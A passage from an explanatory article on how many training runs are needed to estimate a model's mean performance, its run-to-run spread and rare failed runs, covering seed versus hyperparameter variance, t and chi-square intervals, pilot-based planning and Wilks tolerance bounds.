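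Resampling the data produced the most variance. New starting weights generally produced less than half as much, about the same as a new data order. On average, the search methods also produced about as much variance as new starting weights.

Resampling changed the test examples as well as the training examples. On the three classification tasks, the resulting spread was about what a test set of that size would produce by itself, so the largest source of variation was mostly test-set noise. The result for tuning may partly reflect ordinary variation between runs. Changing a single weight very slightly can alter a model as much as a new seed does, so changing the learning rate could do the same even if both learning rates were equally good.

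In a further, more direct test of the effect of tuning only once, Bouthillier and colleagues repeated the tune-once method 20 times for each task, with up to 100 runs each time, and measured how much the averages varied.

| What changed between the 100 runs | Number of independent repeats they were worth |
|---|---|
| Starting weights only | 2 at best |
| Data split only | 2 to 10, depending on the task |
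| Everything except hyperparameters | 2 to 100, depending on the task |

The last row corresponds to a ρ between about 0.5 and almost 0. Only the protein task reached 100. These figures are rough because a standard deviation estimated from 20 averages is imprecise, so a value of 2 could be anywhere from about 1 to 3.5. Even so, the usual practice of changing only the starting weights did badly. One hundred fully retuned repeats took 1,070 hours, compared with 21 hours for 100 runs after a single search.

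All of this evidence is from 2021 and is in-distribution. The test examples came from the same datasets as the training examples, so the ranking of sources and the values of ρ may not hold under shift. The language models also all started from one pretrained copy of BERT, so the results leave out variation from pretraining.

### Why more variation gives a better average

The table shows that changing more things between runs made the average more reliable, even though each extra source of randomness makes the scores scatter more.

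Whatever a developer keeps fixed affects every run in the same direction, so averaging more runs doesn't remove its effect. In the tumor example, suppose half of the single-run variance of 16 comes from the choice of training images and half from starting weights and data order. A developer who keeps the training set fixed sees a spread of only 2.8 points and reports a standard error of 0.9 from ten runs. But the runs share both the hyperparameter search and the training set, which together account for 12 of the total variance of 20. This raises ρ to 0.6 and the true standard error to 3.6 points. Drawing a new training set for each run increases the observed spread to 4 points and reduces the true standard error to 2.4.

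Bouthillier and colleagues found the same pattern in their experiments. When they randomized more sources of variation, the correlation between runs fell sharply, but the bias from tuning hyperparameters only once hardly changed.

### Settings against seeds

Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) compared hyperparameters with seeds in a much larger experiment, *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*. They used recorded data to train agents to control robots and play video games, with ten algorithms and 114 datasets. Scores varied more across hyperparameter settings than across seeds in 92% of 731 algorithm-dataset combinations, or 83% after they removed outlying settings. But among the best quarter of settings, the two kinds of variation were about equal.

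The 92% figure covers the whole search space, including many settings that no developer would keep. Tuning normally ends near the top, so the comparison within the best quarter better reflects the variation that remains after tuning. That comparison agrees with the 2021 finding that tuning and starting weights matter about equally.

That agreement depends on measuring the score that the search optimized. A search discards settings that do badly on that score, but it may keep settings that do badly on another. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) gives an example outside distribution shift. In fine-tuned GPT-2 models, the spread of a privacy measure across settings was about twice its spread across seeds in most conditions.

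### Tuning for a hospital nobody has seen

When a developer tunes a model on held-out images from the training hospitals, its behavior at other hospitals can still vary. Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, studied this problem on chemistry and biology tasks. In each replication, they trained models with 48 different settings and compared how the settings ranked on validation data and on deployment data. The rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders match and 0 when they are unrelated, was between 0.44 and 0.77 for predicting properties of molecules, 0.19 for predicting responses to unfamiliar drugs, and 0.01 and −0.10 for two protein tasks.

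On the task with the negative correlation, the best setting for deployment typically had about twice the learning rate and four times the network width of the setting with the best validation score. This difference recurred across replications, so chance in a single search does not explain it. The protein variants in the deployment data were all fitter than any in the training data, and validation could not test that kind of extrapolation. Retuning for every repeat averages out the randomness of the search but does not correct the bias from choosing settings by validation score.

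Sometimes the search chooses between settings that perform equally well under shift. Kutlusan and Li (2026), in *Medical Image Segmentation*, adapted a pretrained image model to outline lesions in breast ultrasound scans. Increasing the adaptation's capacity eightfold raised the overlap with the reference outlines by 0.046 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for validation images from the training source, but changed it by less than 0.005 for scans from two other institutions. Each figure comes from a single seed, so small differences could be noise.

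Older work supports this. Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Baselines in the Wild*, found only a weak correlation between validation and test performance on iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs from camera traps.

Tuning on data from the new hospital avoids the mismatch, but the scores used for tuning are no longer a fair test. If 20 settings are equally good and luck gives each score a standard deviation of 2 points, the best score will be about 3.7 points too high on average. Retraining with the chosen setting and scoring on fresh images removes this inflation. But because the hospital's labeled images helped choose the model, the result still doesn't measure performance at an unseen hospital.

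Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, showed how much the choice of validation data matters. They built DomainBed, a collection of seven image datasets, each divided into domains such as photographs and sketches. They trained models on all domains but one, tested them on the one left out, and compared three ways of choosing hyperparameters. The table shows average accuracy for ordinary training and for IRM, a method designed to learn features that work equally well in every training domain.

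| Validation data | Ordinary training, all datasets | IRM, all datasets | Ordinary training, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training domains | 67.0% | 66.0% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training domain left out in turn | 63.8% | 62.9% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Images from the test domain | 68.9% | 69.2% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM scores lower than ordinary training in the first row and higher in the last, mostly because of Colored MNIST, a set of artificially colored digits. Leaving out each training domain in turn did worst, even though it seems to be the best imitation of a new domain. Most of that gap also comes from Colored MNIST, and without it ordinary training loses only 0.8 points.

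Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, tested a refined version of leave-one-out selection. The rule keeps the 16 settings with the best ordinary validation scores, then picks the one that does best and most consistently on left-out training domains. Zaveri developed the rule on two datasets, then tested it unchanged on two others. The settings it selected had better consistency scores than the ordinary choice in all 14 test domains, but better test accuracy in only five. The average accuracy gain was 0.1 points, with an interval from −0.7 to 1.0. When Zaveri trained both choices with five matched seeds, which one was more accurate depended on the seed in 11 of the 14 domains. Training lasted only 200 steps, which may have made the seeds matter more than usual.

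In WILDS, Koh and colleagues tuned on a validation set from some domains outside the training data and tested on others. This gave similar or slightly better results under shift than tuning on in-distribution data. But *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025), which tests models on new combinations of familiar attributes, found that ordinary validation usually selected better models, although these were still on average 9.26% less accurate than the best available choice.

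### How benchmarks repeat the search

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz were unusual in repeating the search as well as the training. For each algorithm and test domain, they tried 20 random settings and kept the best one. They then repeated the entire study three times with new settings, starting weights and data splits, training 45,900 networks in total. This is the ideal method with k = 3, so the repeats are independent but very few. Ordinary training on PACS, for example, averaged 85.7% accuracy with a standard error of 0.5. With three repeats, the 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors either side, from about 83.5 to 87.9%.

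Testing 20 settings with three repeats each is still common. *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (2026) reports 240 runs for each benchmark with four domains, and selects on the training domains only. *Moment Alignment* (2025) cuts the search to five settings with three runs each, citing limited time and resources, and *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) tries 20 settings but uses only two seeds. Both select on data from the test domain. *Moment Alignment* defends this by arguing that practitioners are unlikely to deploy a model without checking it on at least a little data from where it will be used. That is reasonable for a hospital that can label some of its own images, but the scores don't apply to a hospital that can't.

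Sixty runs can be split into three searches of 20 fresh settings each, which gives three independent repeats, or used to train one list of 20 settings with three seeds each, which amounts to a single search. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) uses the single-search design. It picks the setting with the best average validation score over three seeds, then reports the mean and standard deviation of the same three runs on the test domain. Averaging over seeds makes the choice of setting less dependent on luck, but the reported spread still leaves out variation from tuning.

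More thorough repetition is feasible when runs take little compute. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, Zaveri repeated a complete search of 100 settings ten times for each of four tuning methods. The final accuracy, averaged over four test domains, had a spread of 1.7 to 2.2 points on PACS and 0.3 to 0.4 on product reviews. Even these spreads exclude variation from the choice of data splits, which stayed the same throughout.

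### Which runs to count

Whether ten runs at one setting are independent depends on what they are supposed to represent. Suppose the tumor developer's search space also contains a setting C that the search never happens to pick. C does about as well as A and B in-distribution but averages 65% at the new hospital, again with a spread of 4 points.

| Population of runs | Mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|
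| Fixed recipe: setting A with new seeds | 76% | 4.0 |
| Retuned recipe: a new search each time, ending at A or B | 74% | 4.5 |
| Range of recipes: A, B and C equally often | 71% | 6.1 |

All three rows are correct, but each applies to a different question. A hospital whose supplier will retrain the classifier every year with setting A needs the fixed-recipe row. For that purpose, ten runs at setting A are ten independent draws, and more searches would not help. The ten Camelyon17 runs in WILDS also share one tuned setting, so their mean and spread describe training at that setting.

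A researcher who publishes a method for others to tune on their own data makes a claim about the whole procedure, including tuning. A single hyperparameter search then counts as one independent sample, no matter how many seeds the researcher runs with the hyperparameters it selects.

Runs across a range of recipes suit broader claims, such as whether networks trained on a certain kind of data tend to learn a shortcut. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (2026) comes close to this design. It combines default and randomly drawn settings with three trial seeds and averages all 540 runs with equal weight, without picking a best setting.

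The choice of which recipes count as reasonable can change the result completely. In Omi and colleagues' experiment, settings mattered more than seeds across the full range but not within the best quarter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues argue that the settings that matter in practice are those with high accuracy on the reference distribution, the data the model is tuned for. This limit is sensible for studying underspecification because it keeps settings that a developer could not tell apart by ordinary testing. It would keep setting C, even though this search never chose it. A tester should set the cutoff before looking at scores under shift, because removing C afterward would raise the mean from 71% to 74% and leave out the worst models that ordinary validation allows.

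## How many runs it takes to estimate the mean and the spread

Once a tester has decided which runs to count, standard formulas give the precision of the mean and the spread, assuming that the runs are independent and their scores roughly follow a bell curve. At 95% confidence, ten runs estimate the mean to within about 0.7 standard deviations, but the true spread could be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.8 times the observed one.

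### The interval for the mean

Let x̄ be the average score of n runs, s their observed spread, and μ the procedure's true mean. With few runs, the multiplier for the interval comes from the ratio

t = (x̄ − μ) / (s/√n)

which follows Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. Its 95% limits, ±t*, are ±4.30 for three runs, ±2.78 for five and ±2.26 for ten. Solving for μ gives the interval

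x̄ ± t* × s/√n.

With three runs, the half-width of the 95% confidence interval for the mean is 4.30/√3 (about 2.5) times the observed spread. With five runs, it is 1.24 times the spread. Reducing it to half the spread takes 18 runs, and reducing it to a quarter takes 64.

Researchers still often use the large-sample multiplier, 1.96, when they have very few runs. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) discusses how much results vary with only a few seeds, then gives an interval formula with 1.96. Such an interval contains the true mean only 81% of the time with three runs and 88% with five. *When Stillness Looks Fake* (2026), a study of deepfake detectors, uses three seeds and takes its multiplier from the t distribution with two degrees of freedom, which is the right choice for the variation between seeds.

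### The interval for the spread

The interval for the true spread, σ, relies on another standard result. If scores follow a bell curve, the quantity

(n − 1)s²/σ²

follows a chi-square distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of a sum of n − 1 squared independent draws from a standard bell curve. With five runs, it lies between 0.484 and 11.14 in 95% of experiments. Solving for σ gives a lower limit of s × √(4/11.14), or 0.60s, and an upper limit of s × √(4/0.484), or 2.9s. The five invented tumor classifiers from the start had a spread of 7.1 points, so their procedure's true spread could be anywhere from 4.2 to 20.3.

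The upper limit is much further from s than the lower one, because a few runs can easily give similar results by chance even if the procedure varies a lot, but are unlikely to give very different results if it varies little.

| Runs | Half-width of the interval for the mean | Interval for the spread | Typical error of the observed spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.48 | 0.52 to 6.3 | 50% |
| 5 | 1.24 | 0.60 to 2.9 | 35% |
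| 10 | 0.72 | 0.69 to 1.8 | 24% |
| 20 | 0.47 | 0.76 to 1.46 | 16% |
| 30 | 0.37 | 0.80 to 1.34 | 13% |
| 50 | 0.28 | 0.84 to 1.25 | 10% |

The two middle columns are multiples of the observed spread. The last column follows the rule that the relative error of s is about

1/√(2(n − 1)).

If results follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the sample variance s² from n runs has a variance of 2σ⁴/(n − 1), so its typical relative error is √(2/(n − 1)). Taking a square root halves a small relative error, so the typical relative error of the sample standard deviation s is about 1/√(2(n − 1)). Reducing that error to 20% takes 14 runs, and reducing it to 10% takes 51. Being 95% confident that s is within 10% of σ takes 193 runs.

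Across the ten Camelyon17 runs, accuracy had a spread of 6.4 points at the new hospital, with an interval from 4.4 to 11.7, and a spread of 5.2 points in-distribution, with an interval from 3.6 to 9.5. Average accuracy clearly dropped at the new hospital, but ten runs are too few to establish that accuracy varies more there than in-distribution.

### Three seeds of a 35-billion-weight model

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned several language models to reason in Greek. They spent weeks interpreting accuracy differences between training sets and schedules before they retrained one configuration of a 35-billion-parameter model, changing only the seed. The benchmark was not a stress test, but the same calculations apply. The three runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a range of 7.7 points and a spread (standard deviation) of 4.4 points. The 95% confidence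 interval is 2.3 to 27.7 points for the spread and 73.8% ± 10.9 points for the mean.

They concluded that the variation between seeds was larger than the effect of any change they had made to the data or the recipe. Three runs support some versions of this conclusion but not others.

The runs differed by more than test-set noise. By the paper's estimate, the choice of 1,000 questions adds about 3.4 points of uncertainty either way. Noise of that size would rarely put the best and worst of three runs more than 6 points apart. The lowest-scoring run also failed to give its answer in the requested form on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two.

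It is less clear that the spread is larger than the effects. The 7.7-point figure is a range, which tends to grow as runs are added. The spread of 4.4 points is smaller than the largest listed effect, 6.3 points, and its lower limit of 2.3 points is also below another effect of 3.2 points.

The practical advice not to trust a difference between two single runs holds up better. Two runs of the same procedure will differ by up to 2.77 times the spread 95% of the time. Even if the true spread is only 2.3 points, that is 6.3 points, so chance could just about produce the largest effect. Kirouane and Petrocheilos also describe a 6.9-point drop from the original model to one of the fine-tuned ones as within seed variation, but the case for that is weaker. The original model is fixed, so only the fine-tuned model varies, and the threshold is 1.96 times the spread. That could be as low as 4.5 points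 if the spread is 2.3, or 8.6 if it is 4.4.

Their estimate of how many runs they would have needed is too imprecise to be of much use. They calculated that a 90% chance of detection would take about 11 runs per method for the 6.3-point effect and about 40 for the 3.2-point effect. With the low and high ends of the interval for the spread, the same formula gives 3 and about 400 runs for the 6.3-point effect, and 11 and about 1,570 for the 3.2-point effect.

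They also suggest that the low score is an occasional failure that happens in roughly one run in three, but one failure in three runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere between 1% and 91%. Other runs in the same project suggest that the failure rate, or at least the spread, is toward the lower end. Nine runs with a second training phase all scored between 64.4% and 69.9%, so their standard deviation was at most 2.9 points, even though they did not all use the same version of the training data. But those runs used a different recipe, which may be more stable.

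Three runs were plenty for another measure, the length of the model's reasoning. The fine-tuned models had median lengths of 132, 148 and 152 words, against 1,010 for the original model. The paper describes length as stable across seeds and accuracy as unstable, but relative to the mean, length varied slightly more than accuracy (7% against 6%). The two measures differ in the size of the effect. Fine-tuning shortened the reasoning by about 860 words, far more than the spread of 10.6 words or even its upper limit of 67.

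### Why resampling three runs doesn't help

The observed spread s is also slightly too low on average, even though the variance s² is right on average. For example, if s² is equally likely to be 1 or 9, it averages 5, whose square root is 2.24, but s averages 2. For bell-shaped scores, s is too low by 11% on average with three runs, 6% with five and 3% with ten. Dividing s by 0.886, 0.940 or 0.973 respectively removes the bias, which would raise the 4.4 points above to 5.0. The t and chi-square intervals already allow for the bias, so they use the uncorrected s.

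The bias matters most when someone averages the standard deviations of many three-run experiments, because averaging does not remove it. Averaging the variances and then taking the square root is better. If ten configurations have the same true spread, three runs of each give 20 degrees of freedom, as many as 21 runs of one configuration.

Many researchers try to avoid the bell-curve assumption with a bootstrap. They draw n scores at random from the n they have, allowing repeats, and calculate the average. They repeat this thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the averages as the interval. This works well with large samples, but Hesterberg (2014) warns in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* that it does not overcome the weakness of small ones.

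With three runs, a 95% percentile bootstrap interval extends exactly from the lowest score to the highest. Three scores can be drawn from three with replacement in 27 equally likely ways, and one of these picks the lowest score every time. Its probability is 1/27, or 3.7%, which is more than the 2.5% that the interval leaves out at each end. The same is true of the highest score. For the Greek model, the interval would be 68.7 to 76.4%, about a third as wide as the t interval. If the distribution of scores is symmetric, all three runs fall on the same side of the true mean a quarter of the time, so the interval contains the true mean only 75% of the time. With five runs, it does so roughly 85% of the time.

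A bootstrap for the spread does even worse. No set of three scores drawn from 68.7, 76.2 and 76.4 has a standard deviation above 4.5 points, so the bootstrap's upper limit cannot exceed 4.5, whereas the chi-square limit is 27.7. Hesterberg recommends 10,000 or more draws for routine use, but extra draws only make the calculation more exact and do not make up for having only three runs.

Intervals that are too narrow make identical methods look different. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) compared two reinforcement-learning algorithms on a simulated running task, with five seeds each. The bootstrap interval for the difference in reward was 259 to 1,564, which excludes zero, and a t-test also found a significant difference (p = 0.031), but the algorithms' true performance was the same. One false positive proves little, because even a valid test gives one in 5% of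 comparisons between equally good algorithms, but the bootstrap would give one about 12% of the time with five normally distributed scores per algorithm.

### When a few runs fail badly

Neither the t nor the chi-square interval is reliable when a small share of runs forms a separate, bad cluster. Suppose 95% of runs average 85% accuracy at a new hospital and 5% average 45%, with a spread of 2 points within each group. The true mean is 83% and the true spread is 8.9 points. A tester who trains 50 models will see a different spread depending on how many bad runs happen to turn up:

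| Bad runs among 50 | Chance | Observed spread | 95% chi-square interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 2.0 | 1.7 to 2.5 |
| 1 | 20% | 6.0 | 5.0 to 7.5 |
| 2 | 26% | 8.2 | 6.8 to 10.2 |
| 3 | 22% | 9.8 | 8.2 to 12.2 |
| 4 or more | 24% | 11.1 or more | 9.3 or higher, to 13.9 or higher |

The interval for the spread contains the true value of 8.9 points only when the sample includes two or three bad runs, which happens about half the time instead of 95% of the time. The interval for the mean can also miss, since a sample of ten runs has a 60% chance of including no bad run, and its interval will then usually lie entirely above the true mean of 83%.

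The general formula for the error of s uses the fourth moment, the average fourth power of the distance from the mean. Dividing this by σ⁴ and subtracting 3 gives the excess kurtosis κ, which is 0 for a bell curve and large when rare scores lie far from the rest. The relative error of s is then about

½ × √(2/(n − 1) + κ/n).

With κ = 0, this reduces to the earlier rule. If the runs form two tight clusters, with a share p of them in one cluster, κ = 1/(p(1 − p)) − 6, which is 15 when p is 5%. The relative error with 50 runs is then 29%, nearly three times the 10% in the first table. Reducing it to 10% would take about 430 runs instead of 51.

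Clusters cause this problem only when one of them is rare. If one run in five fails, κ is 0.25 and the ordinary rule works. If half the runs fail, κ is −2 and the spread is easier to estimate than for a bell curve.

The correction requires κ, but a small sample cannot show that κ is large. The excess kurtosis calculated from five runs can never exceed 0.25, however extreme the outlier. A sample with no bad runs will give an estimate of κ near zero, so the correction only helps after the rare cluster has appeared. Once it has, the tester should report the share of failed runs and give a separate mean and spread for the failed runs and the rest. Finding out whether such a cluster exists means estimating low quantiles, which requires different calculations.

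### Planning from a pilot

The number of runs needed to estimate the spread to a given relative error doesn't depend on the spread, so a tester who expects a bell curve can read it from the table. For the mean, the tester needs to know the spread first. To get an interval of ±h, the number of runs is roughly

n = (1.96σ/h)²,

plus two or three to allow for the t distribution.

*The FID Lottery* applies this formula to image generators. Across 76 combinations of model and training length, the spread between training seeds was typically 1.3% of the quality score. The paper recommends at least 25 seeds to measure a score of 15 to within ±0.1. Its formula gives 15 seeds at the typical spread and 26 at a spread of 1.73%, which is near the noisy end of the range.

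Most testers have no such survey and have to run a pilot, a small first batch of complete training runs, to estimate the spread between runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), on reinforcement learning for language models, warns against substituting the variation in a score during one run or the noise of a single evaluation. It calculates that with a spread of 5 points between runs, detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 runs per method, and detecting a 2-point gain takes about 99.

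*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends running a pilot of about ten seeds and putting its standard deviation straight into the sample-size formula. This will often give too few runs, because a ten-run pilot underestimates the true spread 56% of the time and a three-run pilot 63%. Browne (1995), in *On the use of a pilot sample for sample size determination*, showed that planning with an upper confidence limit for the spread solves this. With an 80% limit, at least 80% of studies will have the power they planned for.

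To find the 80% upper limit, the tester multiplies the pilot's variance by k/χ². Here k is the pilot's degrees of freedom, and χ² is the value that a chi-square variable with k degrees of freedom falls below 20% of the time. The table shows the result for a pilot with an observed spread of 7.1 points and a target of ±3 points for the mean.

| Pilot runs | Multiplier for the spread | Spread to plan with | Total runs needed |
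|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.12 | 15.0 | 99 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 11.0 | 55 |
| 10 | 1.29 | 9.1 | 39 |
| 20 | 1.18 | 8.3 | 33 |

Using the pilot's own 7.1 points would give 24 runs. The larger totals allow for uncertainty about the spread, and a longer pilot reduces them. Whitehead, Julious and colleagues (2016), in *Estimating the sample size for a pilot randomised trial*, worked out which pilot size minimizes the total number of patients across the pilot and main trial. For a main trial designed to detect a difference of half a standard deviation with 90% power, using the 80% limit, the total is smallest with 16 patients per group in the pilot and 108 in the main trial. They prefer a less cautious adjustment that aims for the right power on average, not in 80% of studies. With 20 patients in the pilot, it enlarges the main trial by 16% instead of 40%. O'Neill's *Sample size determination with a pilot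 study* derives an allowance for the uncertain variance directly for confidence intervals.

In those trials, the pilot patients do not count toward the main result. Training runs can count if nothing about the procedure has changed, so a pilot of ten wastes nothing when the total will be 39. A reasonable plan is therefore:

1. Choose the half-width h before looking at any scores.
2. Train five to ten models, redrawing everything that should vary between runs, and score them on a test set large enough to keep test-set noise small.
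3. Plot the scores. If one or two lie far from the rest, the formulas above don't apply, and the tester should plan to estimate the failure rate instead.
4. Otherwise, multiply the spread by the factor for the 80% upper limit and calculate n.
5. Train the remaining runs and calculate the interval from all n.

If scores are normally distributed, choosing the number of runs from the pilot's spread does not bias the estimated mean, because a sample's mean and spread are independent. It does make the final interval very slightly too narrow. A tester who instead checks the interval after every run and stops once it looks narrow enough will tend to stop when the runs happen to lie close together. With only a few runs, this can make the interval much too narrow.

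## How many runs it takes to find rare bad runs

If one run in ten fails at a new hospital, a developer who trains five models will probably see no failure, so the mean and spread of the five scores will look excellent. The rarer the failure, the more runs the developer needs to find one.

### Worst run, low quantile, worst group

Testers use "worst case" for three quantities that behave very differently.

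The lowest score observed depends on how many runs are trained. If scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 73% and a standard deviation of 7.1 points, the lowest of five runs averages 65% and the lowest of 100 averages 55%. A developer who trains more models will therefore tend to report a lower minimum score, even with the same training procedure.

A low quantile is a property of the training procedure, so training more models gives a more precise estimate of it but does not lower the quantile itself. In the same example, the 5% quantile is about 61%.

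A trained model's worst group is the kind of patient, image or sentence on which it scores lowest. The HANS results of McCoy and colleagues show how this differs from a bad run. On passive sentences where the word-overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer, none of the 100 BERT models scored above 4%. A tester could have found that weakness with a single run, and retraining would not have fixed it. On sentences with the subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, so the choice of run mattered a great deal.

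To find rare runs that do badly on some group, a tester can take each run's worst-group score and study the low quantiles of those scores. Each group needs many test examples, however, because the lowest of several noisy scores underestimates the true worst-group accuracy on average. If a model has a true accuracy of 80% on each of eight groups, and the test set has 100 examples per group, its lowest group score will average about 74%.

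### From one formula to 29, 59 and 299 runs

Call a run bad if it belongs to the worst fraction p of all the runs a procedure could produce. One run avoids that fraction with probability 1 − p. If the runs are independent, all n of them avoid it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of getting at least one bad run is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Setting this to 0.95 and solving for n gives

n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p), rounded up.

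| Fraction of runs to reach | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 50% | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Worst 20% | 11 | 14 | 21 |
| Worst 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| Worst 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| Worst 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |

Paradžik (2026) derives the figure of 29 in a blog post and notes that the number of runs needed depends much more on the fraction than on the confidence. Going from 95% to 99% confidence raises the number from 29 to 44, while going from the worst 10% to the worst 1% at 95% confidence raises it to 299.

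The same calculation gives a tolerance bound, a limit that a stated fraction of all possible runs will satisfy, with stated confidence. If a sample of 29 runs includes one from the worst 10%, the lowest score in the sample cannot be above the 10% quantile. A tester can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that at least 90% of all runs score no lower than the worst of the 29. Samuel Wilks published the method in 1941, after Walter Shewhart asked for a way to make guarantees about mass-produced parts. The method is distribution-free, meaning that it holds whatever shape the distribution of scores takes.

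The bound requires independent runs from the right population. If all 59 models share one hyperparameter search or one pretrained checkpoint, the bound covers only further runs that share it too. It also applies only to the hospital where the tester measured the scores. The bound covers measured scores, which include test-set noise. If 59 equally good models each have 2 points of noise, the lowest will score about 4.6 points below their true accuracy, so the bound is too cautious as a statement about true accuracy.

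Even without noise, the bound is a poor estimate of the quantile. On average, only one run in 60 scores below the lowest of 59, so that lowest score is usually well below the 5% quantile. Nuclear engineers apply the same rule to the highest result from computer simulations. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks’ One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, found that the limit from 59 simulations tends to be well above the 95th percentile. *Wilks’ formula applied to computational tools* attributes the method's popularity to its simplicity and its fit with existing regulation, and discusses when analysts may need to use a less extreme value.

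*Non-Parametric Tolerance Limits* (Murphy, 1948) plots curves for bounds of that kind. For the worst 5% at 95% confidence, a tester needs 93 runs to use the second-lowest score and 124 to use the third-lowest. The extra runs bring the bound closer to the 5th percentile and make it less dependent on a single extreme result.

Bounding the quantile from both sides is harder. With 100 runs, between one and nine scores fall below the 5% quantile about 97% of the time. In those cases, the quantile lies between the lowest score and the tenth-lowest, which can be a wide range.

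### No failures in five runs

A failure that affects 10% of training runs has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of not appearing in any of five runs. For a failure that affects 5% of runs, the chance is 77%. After five runs, a tester can be 95% confident only that at least 55% of all runs score no lower than the worst of the five.

The formula also works in reverse. If a tester sees no failures in n runs, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

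upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Runs without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Shortcut, 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |

Doctors use the shortcut in the last column for complications they have not yet seen. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives it for samples of more than 30 patients. The shortcut works because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3. For three to ten runs, the exact formula is better.

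These limits help to interpret some earlier results. Zhao and colleagues' half-billion-parameter Qwen models split into two clusters at 10% exam questions, but with more than 20%, all 80 runs scored around or above chance, so probably fewer than 3.7% of such runs would score near 0%. In PolyPythias, two of the ten largest models failed, which is compatible with a true failure rate from 2.5% to 56%. None of the 40 smaller models failed, so if the smaller sizes shared one failure rate, its upper limit is 7.2%.

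A tester needs a threshold, such as 60% accuracy, to count failures, and should choose it before looking at the scores. Finding a failure takes far fewer runs than measuring how common it is. If one of 29 models fails, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is 0.1% to 18%. Measuring a rate near 10% to within 5 percentage points takes about 140 runs.

The same arithmetic applies to rare successes. McCoy and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment with 5,000 small networks. Most failed to combine lookup tables in new ways, but a small number were good at it. A researcher with only ten runs could easily have concluded that such networks never learn the task.

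### Assuming a bell curve

Because 59 runs are expensive, a tester may prefer to assume a shape for the distribution and extrapolate from fewer. For a bell curve the tolerance bound is

x̄ − k × s,

where x̄ is the average score and s the observed spread. A tester who knew the true mean and spread could use k = 1.645 for the 5% quantile. With few runs k has to be larger, to allow for errors in both estimates. At 95% confidence, the factors in the *Reliability & Life Testing Handbook, Volume 1* are 7.7 for three runs, 4.2 for five and 2.9 for ten. For thirty runs the factor is 2.2.

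For the five invented tumor classifiers, with a mean of 73% and a spread of 7.1 points, this gives 73 − 4.2 × 7.1, or 43%. The developer can claim only that at least 95% of runs score above 43%, although the best estimate of the 5% quantile is 61%. The ten real Camelyon17 runs average 70.3% and give a bound of 52%. With so few runs, the bound is very conservative even when the assumption holds.

The assumption that scores follow a bell curve often doesn't hold. On the HANS pairs with an extra prepositional phrase, the 100 BERT runs averaged 41% accuracy with a standard deviation of 18 points, and a bell curve puts the 5% quantile at a plausible 11%. On the pairs with subject and object swapped, they averaged 19% with a standard deviation of 17 points, and the same calculation gives −9%, which is impossible for an accuracy.

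Runs that fall into two clusters are more dangerous, because the estimate can look reasonable and still be wrong. In an invented population, 90% of runs average 85% accuracy at a new hospital and the other 10% average 45%, with a spread of 2 points within each cluster. The true 5% quantile is 45%, the middle of the bad cluster. The table shows what a tester would typically see at different sample sizes.

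| Sample | Chance | Mean | Spread | Lowest score | Bell-curve bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 runs, none bad | 59% | 85 | 2 | 83 | 77 |
| 5 runs, one bad | 33% | 77 | 18 | 45 | 1 |
| 5 runs, two bad | 7% | 69 | 22 | 44 | below 0 |
| 10 runs, none bad | 35% | 85 | 2 | 82 | 79 |
| 10 runs, one bad | 39% | 81 | 13 | 45 | 44 |
| 10 runs, two bad | 19% | 77 | 17 | 44 | 28 |
| 30 runs, three bad | 24% | 81 | 12 | 43 | 54 |

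Five runs will most likely include no bad ones and lead to a confident claim that 95% of runs score above 77%, even though one run in ten scores about 45%. If the five do include a bad run, the bound drops so low that it is useless. Ten runs with one bad one give a bound that is almost right, but only by luck. Thirty runs with three bad ones, exactly the right share, give a bound of 54%, which is too high.

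Over all possible samples, this nominal 95% bound is correct 41% of the time with five runs, 55% with ten and 15% with thirty. It does worse with thirty runs than with five because, as runs are added, it approaches 61%, the 5% quantile of a normal distribution with this population's mean and standard deviation. The distribution-free method needs 59 runs, but its bound is then correct 95% of the time.

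Anyone who gathers the BERT models' individual scores can repeat the exercise on real data. For example, *feather_berts_96* on Hugging Face includes one model's HANS evaluation file.

A tester can check for clusters before assuming that results follow a bell curve. Zhao and colleagues used Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far the observed distribution is from the closest one with a single peak. For their 80 Qwen runs at the 10% mixture, the test rejected a single peak (p < 0.001), even when they measured loss instead of accuracy. But no such test can detect a cluster that the sample missed, and according to the table, a sample of five runs will most likely miss it.

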